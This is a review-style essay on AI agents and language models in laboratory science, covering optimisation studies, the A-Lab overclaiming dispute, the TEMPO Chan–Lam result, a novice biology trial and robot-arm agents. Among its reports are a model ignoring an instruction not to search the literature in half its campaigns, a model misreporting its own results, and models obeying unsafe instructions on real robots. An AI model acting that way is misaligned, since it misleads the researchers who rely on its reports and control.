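GPT-5.1 also lost track of its own results. It analysed them by running code, and when the code failed it sometimes carried on with missing or outdated information. Batch 13 was identical to batch 12. In batch 15, the model reported that small changes in SDS made little difference, although halving the dose had cut hydrogen production by almost half. It took four more batches to correct the error.

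The most damaging lapse came in batch 29, when the model returned to the best recipe for an hour of light, which used 0.5 millilitres of platinum solution. It had already found that 1.25 millilitres worked better with 15 minutes of light. The mistake carried through the rest of the run, and when the team repeated the last four batches, it recurred in two. In the second run, the analysis failed in four of the ten batches and people had to restart it. Yeow and colleagues blame the failed code and the limited amount of text the model could take in at once. Newer models may well do better on both counts.

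### Language models against Bayesian optimisation

Language models can improve a recipe. GPT-5 helped cut the cost of Ginkgo's protein by 40%, and OpenAI's *AI chemist improves reaction* reports that ideas from GPT-5.4 raised the mean yield of a difficult reaction from 16.6% to 25.2%. But the Liverpool study did not test its language model against an older, cheaper statistical method.

Cissé and colleagues had made that comparison in simulation. They used a computer model of an earlier hydrogen experiment with ten ingredients, which let them repeat whole campaigns and see how much the outcomes varied. They ran 20 campaigns for each method, and each campaign had 15 batches of ten experiments. The methods included plain Bayesian optimisation, language models alone, and a hybrid called BORA. In BORA, a language model chooses the first 50 experiments, and then Bayesian optimisation takes over.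 When progress stalls, the language model is used again, either to propose new experiments or to choose among candidates from the Bayesian optimisation.

| Method | Average best rate (µmol/h) | Standard deviation | Campaigns that found the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation alone | 11.6 | 4.4 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5 alone | 21.3 | 4.6 | 1 of 20 |
| BORA with GPT-5 | 25.1 | 4.2 | 9 of 20 |
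| BORA with o3 | 25.3 | 2.9 | 4 of 20 |
| o3 alone | 26.2 | 2.9 | 9 of 20 |

The maximum possible rate was 28.37. All the hybrids far outperformed Bayesian optimisation alone, and so did o3 alone, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The small difference between o3 alone and o3 in the hybrid could easily be chance (t is about 1). GPT-5 did better in the hybrid than alone, mainly because some of its solo campaigns went badly. But in one hybrid run, GPT-5 wrongly decided that adding a base was harmful and finished at less than half the maximum rate.

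Much of the language models' advantage came at the start. Bayesian optimisation began with 50 random mixtures, most of which made almost no hydrogen. After 25 experiments its average best rate was 0.6, while the hybrids had reached between 7.5 and 12.5. Language models can also generalise across ingredients. When the Liverpool robot first ran this experiment, in 2020, its Bayesian software had to learn separately that each of three dyes was unhelpful, whereas a language model can infer that dyes in general don't work in this experiment.

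The test somewhat favored the language models. The group had already published its 2020 results, and the models sometimes found the paper online. When Cissé and colleagues told GPT-5 not to search the literature, its average performance hardly changed, but it followed the instruction in only half the campaigns. The paper could also have been in its training data. The Bayesian method was also basic. A version designed for problems with many variables did better, though not as well as the hybrids.

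A second simulation, of the ball game pétanque, had no published solutions to copy. Bayesian optimisation averaged 52.6 points out of 100, compared with 99.5 for o3 alone. The language model could use projectile physics to get close to the target, whereas Bayesian optimisation had to find it by sampling. The target was very small, since changing the speed of the throw by a tenth of a metre per second could lower the score by more than a point.

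### Why other studies found the opposite

In 2025, Gupta, Hartford and Liu tested whether language models use experimental results at all (*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*). They had open-source models choose genes to alter or molecules to test. In some runs they shuffled the results, so each experiment was paired with another's outcome. A method that learns from its data should do much worse with false results, but the language models did no worse. Classical methods consistently beat them. *LLMs for Experiment Design in Scientific Domains*, apparently an earlier version of the same study, reports the same finding for closed models as well.

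GPT-5.1 at Liverpool changed its proposals in response to its results. Before any experiments, the combination that later won the first phase appeared in only two of 320 proposals across the 20 trial starts. After 23 batches of data, it made up more than half of the proposals. The model may have relied on the results too heavily, because it then kept returning to the same combination.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this tendency in newer models too. Five leading models were tested on seven sets of existing measurements, including proteins, chemical reactions and catalysts. The models overreacted to new data and chose experiments close to those they had already seen. They mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning but avoided the least-known parts of the search space. Removing the list of past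 experiments from the prompt made them explore again. Giving them a statistical tool that estimated the uncertainty helped only partly.

No set-up that Akke and colleagues tried decisively beat the average statistical method across all seven datasets. That result is hard to reconcile with o3's large win at Liverpool, but the studies differ in several ways that could explain the discrepancy.

One possible explanation is the choice of model. In the Liverpool group's earlier work with GPT-4o-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, the language model alone stalled at much lower hydrogen rates than the hybrid. With o3, that gap disappeared. The models that Gupta and colleagues tested had been trained to follow instructions, and probably had similar weaknesses. But the choice of model cannot be the whole explanation, because Akke and colleagues used strong models from 2026. General ability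 is also a poor guide to performance at closed-loop optimisation. In *Crucible*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on a range of chemistry research tasks, and the best at closed-loop optimisation ranked twelfth overall.

Prior knowledge also helps more on some problems than on others. Textbook chemistry is a good guide to which ingredients might produce hydrogen, and textbook physics is an even better guide to throwing a ball. Gene names may offer less guidance. Akke and colleagues tested the value of this knowledge by replacing chemical names and descriptions with meaningless labels. On average, the knowledge helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments, but the uncertainty was large enough that it may not have helped at all. The models beat the best statistical method on two datasets, solar-cell materials and short peptides. On a chemical reaction, GPT-5.4 and the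 Chinese model Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand, a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst.

The result also depends on the length of the campaign and the size of each batch. A head start matters most when there are few experiments and the statistical method has to begin with random guesses, as in the BORA test. With more experiments or a better-chosen starting set, the statistical method can catch up. Smaller batches give a language model more chances to react, and Cissé and colleagues got their best results from language models alone when the models chose one experiment at a time. At Liverpool, GPT-5.1 had to choose 16 at once, but that does not explain why it lost to the chemists, who worked in batches of the same size and planned their first 96 experiments together.

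A laboratory can combine the two methods by having them take turns, as in BORA, or by using a language model to make the predictions in Bayesian optimisation. In *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning*, Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues (2026) had models such as GPT-4o predict an experiment's outcome from a written description, along with the uncertainty in that prediction. The statistical rule then uses both to pick the next experiment. This approach draws on the model's knowledge of chemistry but leaves the decision of when to explore to a method designed for it.

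## Checking what automated laboratories report: A-Lab and the OpenAI-Molecule.one chemist

A protein's glow and the amount of hydrogen in a vial measure success fairly directly, but many results in chemistry are harder to interpret. An instrument returns a series of peaks, and a person or, in a closed loop, software has to decide which compounds produced them. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, used software for this. Its builders reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new materials, but crystallographers who went through the data concluded that none of them was new. In June 2026, OpenAI and the chemistry company Molecule.one reported that GPT-5.4 had found a way to improve a reaction used in drug discovery. This time, chemists repeated some of the reactions by hand before publication.

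### How A-Lab made and identified its powders

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. It was mainly a machine-learning and robotics project, and it used language processing to extract recipes from published papers. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) searched the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures, for compounds that were predicted to be stable or very nearly stable but were missing from the main database of experimentally known crystals. They then removed compounds that would react with air or whose ingredients were hard to get, which left 58 targets.

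For each target, one model searched 33,343 published procedures for similar materials and proposed up to five recipes based on the ingredients used to make them. A second model set the furnace temperature. Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and grinding balls, baked them for four hours and ground up the product for X-ray analysis. If these recipes failed, an algorithm based on reaction energies chose new ingredients. A-Lab tested about 350 recipes in 17 days, while people refilled powders, cleaned sample holders and dealt with hardware faults.

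Crystals scatter X-rays at particular angles, so each structure produces its own pattern of peaks. The team had no measured patterns for its targets, so it calculated them from the predicted structures. A neural network compared each sample's pattern with the target's calculated pattern and those of known compounds, then estimated how much of each compound was present. Another program checked this estimate by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals in a sample until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. Once the target appeared to make up more than half of the product by weight, A-Lab stopped searching for a better recipe.

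### The crystallographers' objections

The original count was 41 of 58 targets, or 71%, plus two more that succeeded after people reground and reheated the samples. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon criticised the analysis on social media, as Chemistry World (2024) reported. He then reviewed all 43 materials with Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, found at least one error in the analysis of 35 of the 36 materials that A-Lab had classed as full successes. In the other seven of the 43, the target made up less than half of the product.

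The most common error, in 24 of the 36, concerned how atoms are arranged. In a predicted crystal containing magnesium and nickel, each metal has its own positions, but in real crystals similar metals often share positions at random, which chemists call disorder. Standard calculations cannot represent a position that is part magnesium and part nickel, so the Materials Project lists only ordered structures. An ordered structure can therefore look new even when chemists have known the disordered version for decades.

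One example is Mg₃NiO₄. The predicted ordered crystal should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees, but A-Lab's sample had no such peak and matched a well-studied family of crystals in which magnesium and nickel mix freely. Five other materials reported as new were probably lead-antimony compounds described in the 1980s. For some of these, powder X-rays could not have distinguished the ordered version from the disordered one, because tin and antimony have nearly the same number of electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally.

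Leeman and colleagues also judged that 18 of the 36 fits were too poor to identify anything. In eight cases, the structure used for the fit was not the one that had been predicted, and three of the compounds were already in the database of known crystals. (Some materials had more than one error.)

A closed loop can optimise only what its instrument measures, as interpreted by its software. More experiments would not have exposed the disorder, because the software would have misread each new pattern in the same way. The Liverpool robot's saturated detector was a simpler case of this problem. A-Lab's mistakes could also have affected its choice of experiments, because it recorded which compounds had formed at each stage and skipped recipes that seemed bound to give the same result, which could cut the number of candidates by up to 80%. Szymanski and colleagues respond that the software generally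 identifies the main compound correctly, and that the search depends on this. But identifying the main compound is not enough to establish that it is new.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World, he agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it doesn't support a claim to have discovered new materials, which has to meet the same standard whether it comes from a person or an autonomous laboratory.

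### What the correction changed

In January 2026, *Nature* published a correction to the paper. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" was meant to indicate new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science." The title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". The team also removed one compound that it had mistakenly included in the training data, which left 40 successes from 57 targets. It then re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 and classed the other four as inconclusive. The success rate is now 63%. (These 36 are not the same set as the 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined.)

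The corrected paper answers the most common objection by broadening its definition of success to include partly disordered versions of a target. That definition is reasonable for testing whether robots can make a predicted composition, but it gives up the claim of discovery. The paper also acknowledges that many samples contain prominent by-products and that, for many targets, earlier experiments had produced the same or closely related compositions. Peer reviewers assessed the new analysis, but A-Lab's own team carried it out.

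Researchers can make the same mistake without a robotic laboratory. Microsoft's MatterGen, a model that generates crystal structures, predicted a tantalum-chromium oxide. Its developers had the compound synthesized and reported it as new. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that it was essentially a disordered compound first described in 1971 and already listed in MatterGen's reference data. The original analysis had also assumed that the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible. Correcting this raised the estimated share of an impurity from 2% to 10%.

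### 10,080 reactions by robot and 28 by hand

The OpenAI project concerned Chan–Lam coupling, which uses copper to form carbon–nitrogen bonds, a kind of bond found in many medicines. The carbon comes from a boronic acid, and in this case the nitrogen came from a primary sulfonamide, a type of molecule common in drug chemistry. This combination usually gives low yields because the sulfonamide reacts weakly and the boronic acid tends to break down before the two can react.

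Chemists asked GPT-5.4 whether a general strategy could improve a class of reactions. The model generated and ranked thousands of proposals, according to OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026). It chose primary sulfonamides as a worthwhile target and suggested adding mild oxidants, including TEMPO. Chemists reviewed the top proposals after each of three phases, gave the model further directions and finally picked four proposals to test. In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* (2026), Jastrzębski, who led the project at Molecule.one, writes that the model at first doubted that TEMPO would help and saw it mainly as a way to study how the reaction works. He thinks the model would probably have dropped the idea if fewer experiments had been possible.

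Molecule.one's own AI system, Maria, turned the proposal into detailed laboratory plans. Chemists made small corrections, the largest of which was to rule out a solvent that might react with the stronger oxidants. They also helped prepare reagents and supplies. *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings* (Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the laboratory ran 10,080 reactions of about 29 microlitres each. The first 5,088 compared ten oxidants across 96 pairs of starting materials. GPT-5.4 then analysed the results and proposed a second round that varied the amounts of TEMPO and copper, among other things. The pipetting robot was an OT-2, so an undetected dispensing failure could look like a poor reaction.

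Under the best conditions, the average estimated yield rose by about half, to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Chemists had already tried TEMPO in the original Chan–Lam research, where it only occasionally worked better than air, but nobody had tested it broadly or developed it for sulfonamides.

These yields are estimates because the instrument measures how much light each product absorbs, and converting that into an amount of product normally requires a pure sample of each one. The team instead calculated how strongly each product should absorb light. An error in that calculation would affect the runs with and without TEMPO equally, so the comparison could still show that TEMPO helps even if the yields were wrong. The share of reactions with yields above 30% is less certain because it depends on the actual yields. Outsiders cannot check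 the conversion because the method is omitted from the preprint's supporting information as confidential. In *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* (Buntz, 2026), Molecule.one's chief executive says the company has no current plan to release the raw screening data either.

The chemists therefore repeated 14 pairs by hand, with and without TEMPO, in nearly 190 times the volume. TEMPO increased the amount of product in 11 of the 14, and more than doubled it in eight. The team had chosen the first four pairs from those that did relatively well with TEMPO in the screen, so they were a somewhat favourable sample. But the chemists also checked these four most rigorously, by purifying the products and measuring them with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which does not depend on the light-absorption calculation.

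| Pair | NMR yield without TEMPO | NMR yield with TEMPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 33% |
| 2 | 27% | 59% |
| 3 | 49% | 42% |
| 4 | 36% | 99% |

In the second pair, the gain was 2.2-fold by NMR, compared with the 3.2-fold estimated from light absorption. The other ten pairs have only light-absorption readings, but they are a better test of how widely TEMPO helps because nine of the ten boronic acids were not in the screen. TEMPO helped in eight of these pairs, made little difference in one, and cut the product by about three-quarters in the other.

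The hand-run reactions make it very likely that TEMPO helps with many such pairs, though the size of the gain is less certain. They are not an independent replication, which OpenAI calls the stronger test. Another laboratory would first have to establish how much TEMPO to use for the last ten pairs, because the preprint lists two molecules for each molecule of sulfonamide and the supporting information lists one.

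### Recipes from a chemist and a language model

Neither project compared a model's recipes with a person's. In *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery*, Bassen, Bunstine and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University did this for a family of layered oxides, which are solid materials like A-Lab's. They had one chemist and a language model each write recipes, and carried out every recipe twice. If both the chemist's and the model's recipes failed, or X-rays showed something unidentified, the researchers gave the results to the chemist and the model and had them try again.

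In the first round, the chemist's recipes for known compounds succeeded 83% of the time and the model's 75%. The difference comes from one of the 12 compounds, LaNiO₃, which the chemist made with a recently developed molten-salt method. For previously unreported compounds, the chemist's rate was 17% and the model's 22%, a difference of one trial in 18. The final rates for these compounds were 22% for the chemist and 14% for the model, a gap that is also within the margin of error. The feedback helped both the chemist and the model make La₄Ni₃O₁₀, a known compound they had failed to make at first.

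The definition of success was generous. A known compound counted even if X-rays detected it only as a minor product. An unreported compound counted if the X-ray pattern had unexplained peaks, whether or not they came from the intended material. After A-Lab, such peaks seem to be a reason for further work rather than a discovery. In one case, the researchers followed up by trying to grow single crystals, which reveal the arrangement of atoms much more fully than a powder does, and found a new compound, Ba₃PtO₅. The chemist's recipe had produced it by accident when an ingredient reacted with the platinum crucible.

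A model may write workable recipes with little knowledge of the particular compound. In *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?*, van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues (2026) made eight oxides under 30 sets of firing conditions each, then showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of recipes and asked which would give the purer product. It was right 72% of the time, and 68% when they hid the names of the target and ingredients. Hiding the temperatures lowered its accuracy by about 14 percentage points. On three materials that nobody had reported making before, it scored 62%, 45% and 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

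### The human cost of checking

None of these teams reported how many hours its checks took, unlike the Liverpool chemists, who logged their time. The published details give some idea of the work for A-Lab, whose experiments took 17 days. Seven people wrote the critique, and they had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs. Their paper appeared a little over three months after A-Lab's, but the correction took more than two years.

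Checking before publication is easier, because the samples and raw data are at hand. van Tilborg and colleagues inspected the X-ray fits for all 233 samples by hand. They could not reliably tell the ordered and disordered versions of one oxide apart, so they left it out of their comparison of known and new materials. At Molecule.one, people had to weigh ingredients and purify products for the hand-run reactions, but there were only 28 such reactions. An easier check was to re-analyse the 192 most important screening reactions with a slower, more precise method. This would have taken about 18 hours of instrument time, and it did not change the conclusions. However, it could not have caught an error in the absorption calculation, because both methods relied on that calculation.

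Zhu and Cai conclude that the range of actions AI agents can take has grown faster than the evidence that their results can be independently verified. Staffing is part of the difficulty. If a crystallographer needed an hour per X-ray pattern, A-Lab's 21 samples a day would occupy two or three people full-time. Checking only the apparent successes would reduce this to about six patterns a day, but would miss any target that the robots made and the software failed to recognise.

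## Handling at the bench: novices with chatbots and robots with coding agents

Ginkgo, Liverpool and A-Lab avoided much of the difficulty of handling materials because their engineers had fixed the containers, positions and most of the movements in advance. In most laboratories, however, researchers work at a bench with bottles, knobs and doors made for human hands, and the written protocol leaves out a lot of what they do. A language model can try to get the protocol carried out by instructing a person or by writing code for a robot arm.

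### 153 novices in a real laboratory

AI companies and governments worry that models could help untrained people do dangerous biology, because the models score well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether those scores carry over to a real laboratory, using a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. One group of 77 could use language models and the internet, while the other 76 could use the internet with all language models blocked.

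The participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Their five tasks ranged from accurate pipetting to keeping human cells alive, and three of these formed a core sequence. Each task had a goal but no protocol. Nobody taught the participants to use the equipment, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The model group used the leading models of the time, such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

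Four people in the model group completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence completed | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture completed | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (about 0.97–1.60) |
| Typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

(The interval for cell culture is a standard approximation from the published percentages.)

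The first interval is wide enough to include models cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but poor evidence that they made no difference.

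The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. The model group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in cell culture came closest to significance, and the model group succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group and 63% of the internet group completed cell culture, a difference that was significant on a one-sided test. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The researchers devised the pooled estimate after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparisons.

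### Tacit skill and wrong answers

One explanation for the low success rates is that lab work requires tacit skills, which people learn by practice or by watching others and which written instructions rarely capture, such as keeping a sample sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Even pipetting was difficult. At first so few people could keep their errors within 5% that on the second day the researchers added a looser limit of 10% so that people could move on to other tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single model. Over the eight weeks, the model group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

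Tacit skill cannot be the whole explanation, though. Cell culture depends heavily on it, and the researchers had expected novices to struggle, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded. In one of the harder tasks, which involved analysing DNA sequences and choosing reagents, the models often gave wrong answers. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Novices usually could not spot the mistakes that an experienced biologist might have caught.

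Many participants also made limited use of the models, and about 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph. But those who used the models most did no better at cell culture than the others, so more use alone would probably not have helped much. Models have become much better at interpreting images and at this kind of analysis since mid-2025, and a repeat of the trial could well find a larger benefit. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the greatest risk from newer models.

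### How a coding agent moves a robot arm

A robot arm starts with no practice either, but an agent can save what works as code and reuse it. Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LabApprentice* at the University of Notre Dame, using Claude Opus 5.5 and a single arm. The arm had a two-fingered gripper and a wrist camera, and two more cameras were aimed at the bench. The instruments were standard, unmodified models. The hot plate had no computer connection, so the arm turned its knobs while a camera read the display.

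Suppose the task is to pour 25 grams of water into a beaker, to within a gram. The agent first reads its skill store, a folder of programs, instructions and notes saved from earlier runs. It then uses a grid drawn over a camera image to read the cup's position in the image, which a stored program converts into a position on the bench. If the store has no program for a step, the agent writes one.

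The agent's code can move the arm only through a separate program, written by the researchers, which rejects moves that are too fast, too low or beyond the limits of the joints. This program also keeps the gripper away from obstacles, but only those that the agent has specified.

After each step, the agent has to record what it believes happened before it reads the instrument that can confirm it, which for pouring is the balance. If the reading disagrees, the agent can change its code and try again. These checks make it harder for an early mistake to go unnoticed until the final result. At the end of the run, the agent saves whatever might be useful next time.

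The agent improved most clearly at splitting water between two dishes. In its first three runs, it never got both dishes right. Some water kept arriving after the agent had told the arm to stop pouring. In the third run, the agent measured this extra water at about 0.8 grams and saved a rule to stop that much earlier. In the next two runs, it filled each dish to within half a gram in a single pour.

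Xu and colleagues also repeated four of the tasks with an empty store to see how much the saved work helped. The times below cover the agent's thinking, its programming and the arm's movements, but not heating or waiting for people.

| Task | First run | Last run | Run with empty store | Fully successful runs with store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour water to a target weight | 21 min | 9 min | 23 min | 3 of 3 |
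| Heat a beaker and reweigh it | 25 min | 20 min | 25 min | 2 of 2 |
| Split water between two dishes | 48 min | 22 min | 79 min | 2 of 5 |
| Calibrate two conductivity cells | 20 min | 15 min | Stopped | 3 of 3 |
| Make and measure a conductive gel | 88 min | – | – | 1 of 1 |

In total, 11 of the 14 runs with the store met every criterion, compared with two of the four that started with an empty one. In one of those two failures, the arm cracked a plastic dish and the operator stopped the run. The numbers are small, and the researchers ran each condition only once. They also corrected some of the agent's notes between runs, but none of its programs, so some of the improvement may be due to their corrections.

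The arm was still slow. Its fastest pour took almost nine minutes, including six of thinking and programming, while a person takes about a minute. The cost of using the model fell from $8.79 for the first pour to $2.30 for the last.

The gel was the most ambitious task because it combined the other four. The agent mixed the ingredients, filled two moulds, heated them for two hours and measured how well the gels conducted electricity. At one point it treated a lid as being in the gripper, but the camera images showed the lid on the bench, and the arm picked it up again. The gels had conductivities of 0.71 and 1.12 siemens per metre, and a gel the researchers made by hand measured 0.71. The result is respectable, though the agent's two gels came from the same mixture and one was over 50% more conductive than the other. The published range for similar gels, 0.01 to 2.2, is too wide to be a demanding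 test.

The gel run took about four hours, including two hours of heating and stirring and another 21 minutes of waiting for the operator. By Amdahl's law, the run would have been only 1.6 times as fast even if the agent and arm had taken no time.

### What the operator did

In the 14 runs with the store, the agent asked the operator for help 31 times. More than half of these requests were to connect, disconnect or move a cable on the instrument that measures conductivity. The researchers had assigned this cable work to the operator from the start. The other requests included wiping up water, refilling a vessel and checking a measurement. Five runs needed no help. Before the gel run, the operator had also put the starting ingredients into their containers.

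About a third of each calibration run was spent waiting for the operator. Switching the connections electronically could remove this delay, since it has little to do with the agent's intelligence.

### New tasks and new laboratories

Other groups have found that saved experience speeds up repeated work. In *LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an agent at Peking University prepares solutions with a robot arm, using 11 types of action that people designed. It saves notes on what worked, for example that a solution starting at pH 7.74 probably needs about 8 grams of acid before the next measurement. With these notes, adjusting the pH took 48% less time. The agent also proposed 60% fewer actions that safety checks had to block, such as reaching for the pH meter while the gripper was still holding a test tube.

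Handling a new task or working in a new laboratory is harder. In *WetRobo*, Oikawa, Endo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a robot arm, cameras, basic control code and recorded demonstrations, then typed one-sentence instructions such as "Open the incubator door." They tried two of the tasks in two laboratories with different grippers, lighting and camera positions.

The agent removed a bottle cap in both laboratories, but took 49 minutes in one and 62 in the other to get a first firm grip. In the faster attempt, the gripper closed on nothing three times. The agent detected each miss because the jaws closed as far as it had commanded and met almost no resistance. It then turned the arm to a different angle and tried again. This time the jaws stopped early and the resistance rose at least fivefold, so the agent twisted the cap three times and lifted it. A vision-language-action model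 that the team had trained on 25 demonstrations from one laboratory removed the cap there but failed in the other.

The agent opened the incubator door in only one of the two laboratories. There, it had been judging the door's angle partly from shadows, and it succeeded after it switched to measuring the angle with a depth camera. The first opening took 2 hours and 40 minutes, according to Xu and colleagues, and a repeat in the same set-up took about three and a half minutes. In the other laboratory, the agent could not line up the gripper reliably from the camera images, so it rightly stopped before touching the door, which someone would still have had to open.

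The most ambitious of these projects is *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Toronto. GPT-6 Astra worked out what a laboratory needed for an experiment and developed whatever was missing. It built a simulated copy of the laboratory from photographs, practised movements in it and refined them on the real robot. To make tiny light-emitting crystals called quantum dots, it issued 236 commands to a pipetting robot, then used a robot arm to move the plate in 19 stages for sealing and measurement. In a separate demonstration, it designed and 3D-printed a missing vial holder, which a robot arm fitted into place.

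The agent's cycle of looking, thinking and coding was too slow for the chemistry, so once a movement worked, the agent saved it as a script that runs without the model and calls the model only when something unexpected happens. Claude did much the same when it aligned a laser in Anthropic's test. Saved scripts make routine work faster, but the result depends on the script detecting when something has gone wrong.

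Bai and colleagues found that some laboratory devices failed without sending an error message, so the agent could not tell failure from success. The arm could push a plate into a tight slot only once it could sense force, because cameras were not precise enough. People also had to tell the agent how deep a needle should go and step in when two agents kept disagreeing. In another group's tests, GPT-6 Astra and other models had followed unsafe instructions on real robots, so the team put its safety limits in separate software.

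### Operating instruments through software

Many instruments already accept commands from a computer, so an agent can operate them without a robot arm. The main risk is then that the agent sends the wrong command. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) describes two ways to connect an agent to an instrument. In the first, used with an atomic-force microscope, which maps a surface by running a fine tip over it, the agent writes Python code that controls the instrument directly. This is probably the microscope in the study that Zhu and Cai cite. In the second, the agent chooses from a short list of permitted operations, which is less flexible but leaves fewer opportunities for a damaging mistake.

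An atomic layer deposition machine at Argonne uses such a menu. It grows very thin films by exposing a surface to two chemicals in turn, and the agent has to choose the supply channels and number of cycles. Nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged 0.96 out of 1 when the request named the chemicals, but 0.82 when it named only the film, such as alumina. On requests that named only the film, GPT-3.5 scored 0.39, GPT-5 scored 0.93 and o3 scored 0.96. Some answers were in the wrong format, and others had the wrong chemicals or settings. The models did worst on rarely published processes and on counterintuitive ones, such as using an oxidant to grow a pure metal.

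In a second test, agents had to use a simulated machine to find the shortest exposure times that still produced a full layer. The agents almost always reported success, and the layers were close to full. But the exposure times varied considerably between runs, even from the same starting point. A factory would want the same answer every time, though a laboratory might accept that variation in exploratory work.

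Success rates also depend heavily on who does the checking. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) reports that an agent wrote correct procedures for simulated laboratories on the first attempt in 97% of 65 trials. Software checked each procedure and sent errors back to the agent before the researchers judged it. One of the two failures was a missing line of code, and in the other the agent mixed colours without fetching a beaker. Xu and colleagues cite a much lower rate from a real automated chemistry laboratory, where experts judged 24.9% of 607 procedures from language-model agents to be executable. The tasks and models differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of simulation alone, but it suggests that success in a simulated laboratory is a poor guide to how often a procedure will work in a real one.

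Agents can now operate some instruments for hours at a time. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) connected an agent to an instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample and identifies them by mass. The agent tested 28 small reactions for making a dye and obtained usable data from 26. It flagged the other two as failed sample transfers, and chemists agreed. It worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results. It also correctly ranked the reactions by how much dye they made, even though some that made very little had used up nearly all of their starting material.

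The agent could use only approved methods and samples, up to a set number of injections, and the software refused 12 requests in the first 52 minutes. These limits were easier for a person to get around. When the researcher decided to test every sample, the interface had no way to raise the approved limit, so someone changed it directly in the database.

Speed is another limit. Xie, He and Castellanos-Gomez (2025), in *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models*, had an agent write and run the code for a simple electrical measurement, but warned that language models were not suited to decisions needed within a fraction of a second. Ordinary control software still has to make those decisions.

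### Who fixes the laboratory at night

Automated laboratories also break down. At A-Lab, racks jam, samples spill and ingredients run out, and the robots cannot always recover by themselves, according to Scientific American. The system emails and Slacks a graduate student, who can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. That may be enough to restart a stalled program, but someone has to be in the laboratory to refill a powder or clean up a spill. If a rack jams at midnight and nobody can get to it until eight, the laboratory loses a night of work, even if its software can plan the next experiment quickly.

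Many of these failures come from handling. *Lab for AI and automation*, from the University of Toronto's Acceleration Consortium, calls robotics "a critical bottleneck" for self-driving laboratories. Robots have trouble seeing transparent, flexible or fragile labware, and their planning software often fails to adapt to unexpected events. The consortium says these weaknesses prevent true round-the-clock operation.

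People are also needed before a run starts. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) describes setting up an experiment on one of its robots as "surprisingly slow". The laboratory has built an agent to translate researchers' goals into the robot's language. The agent helps with programming, but people still do much of the physical preparation. For the quantum dots in Toronto, people mixed the stock solutions in fume hoods and pipetted them into a plate before the robot took over. Ginkgo's staff made the reagents and loaded the machines for GPT-5's experiments.

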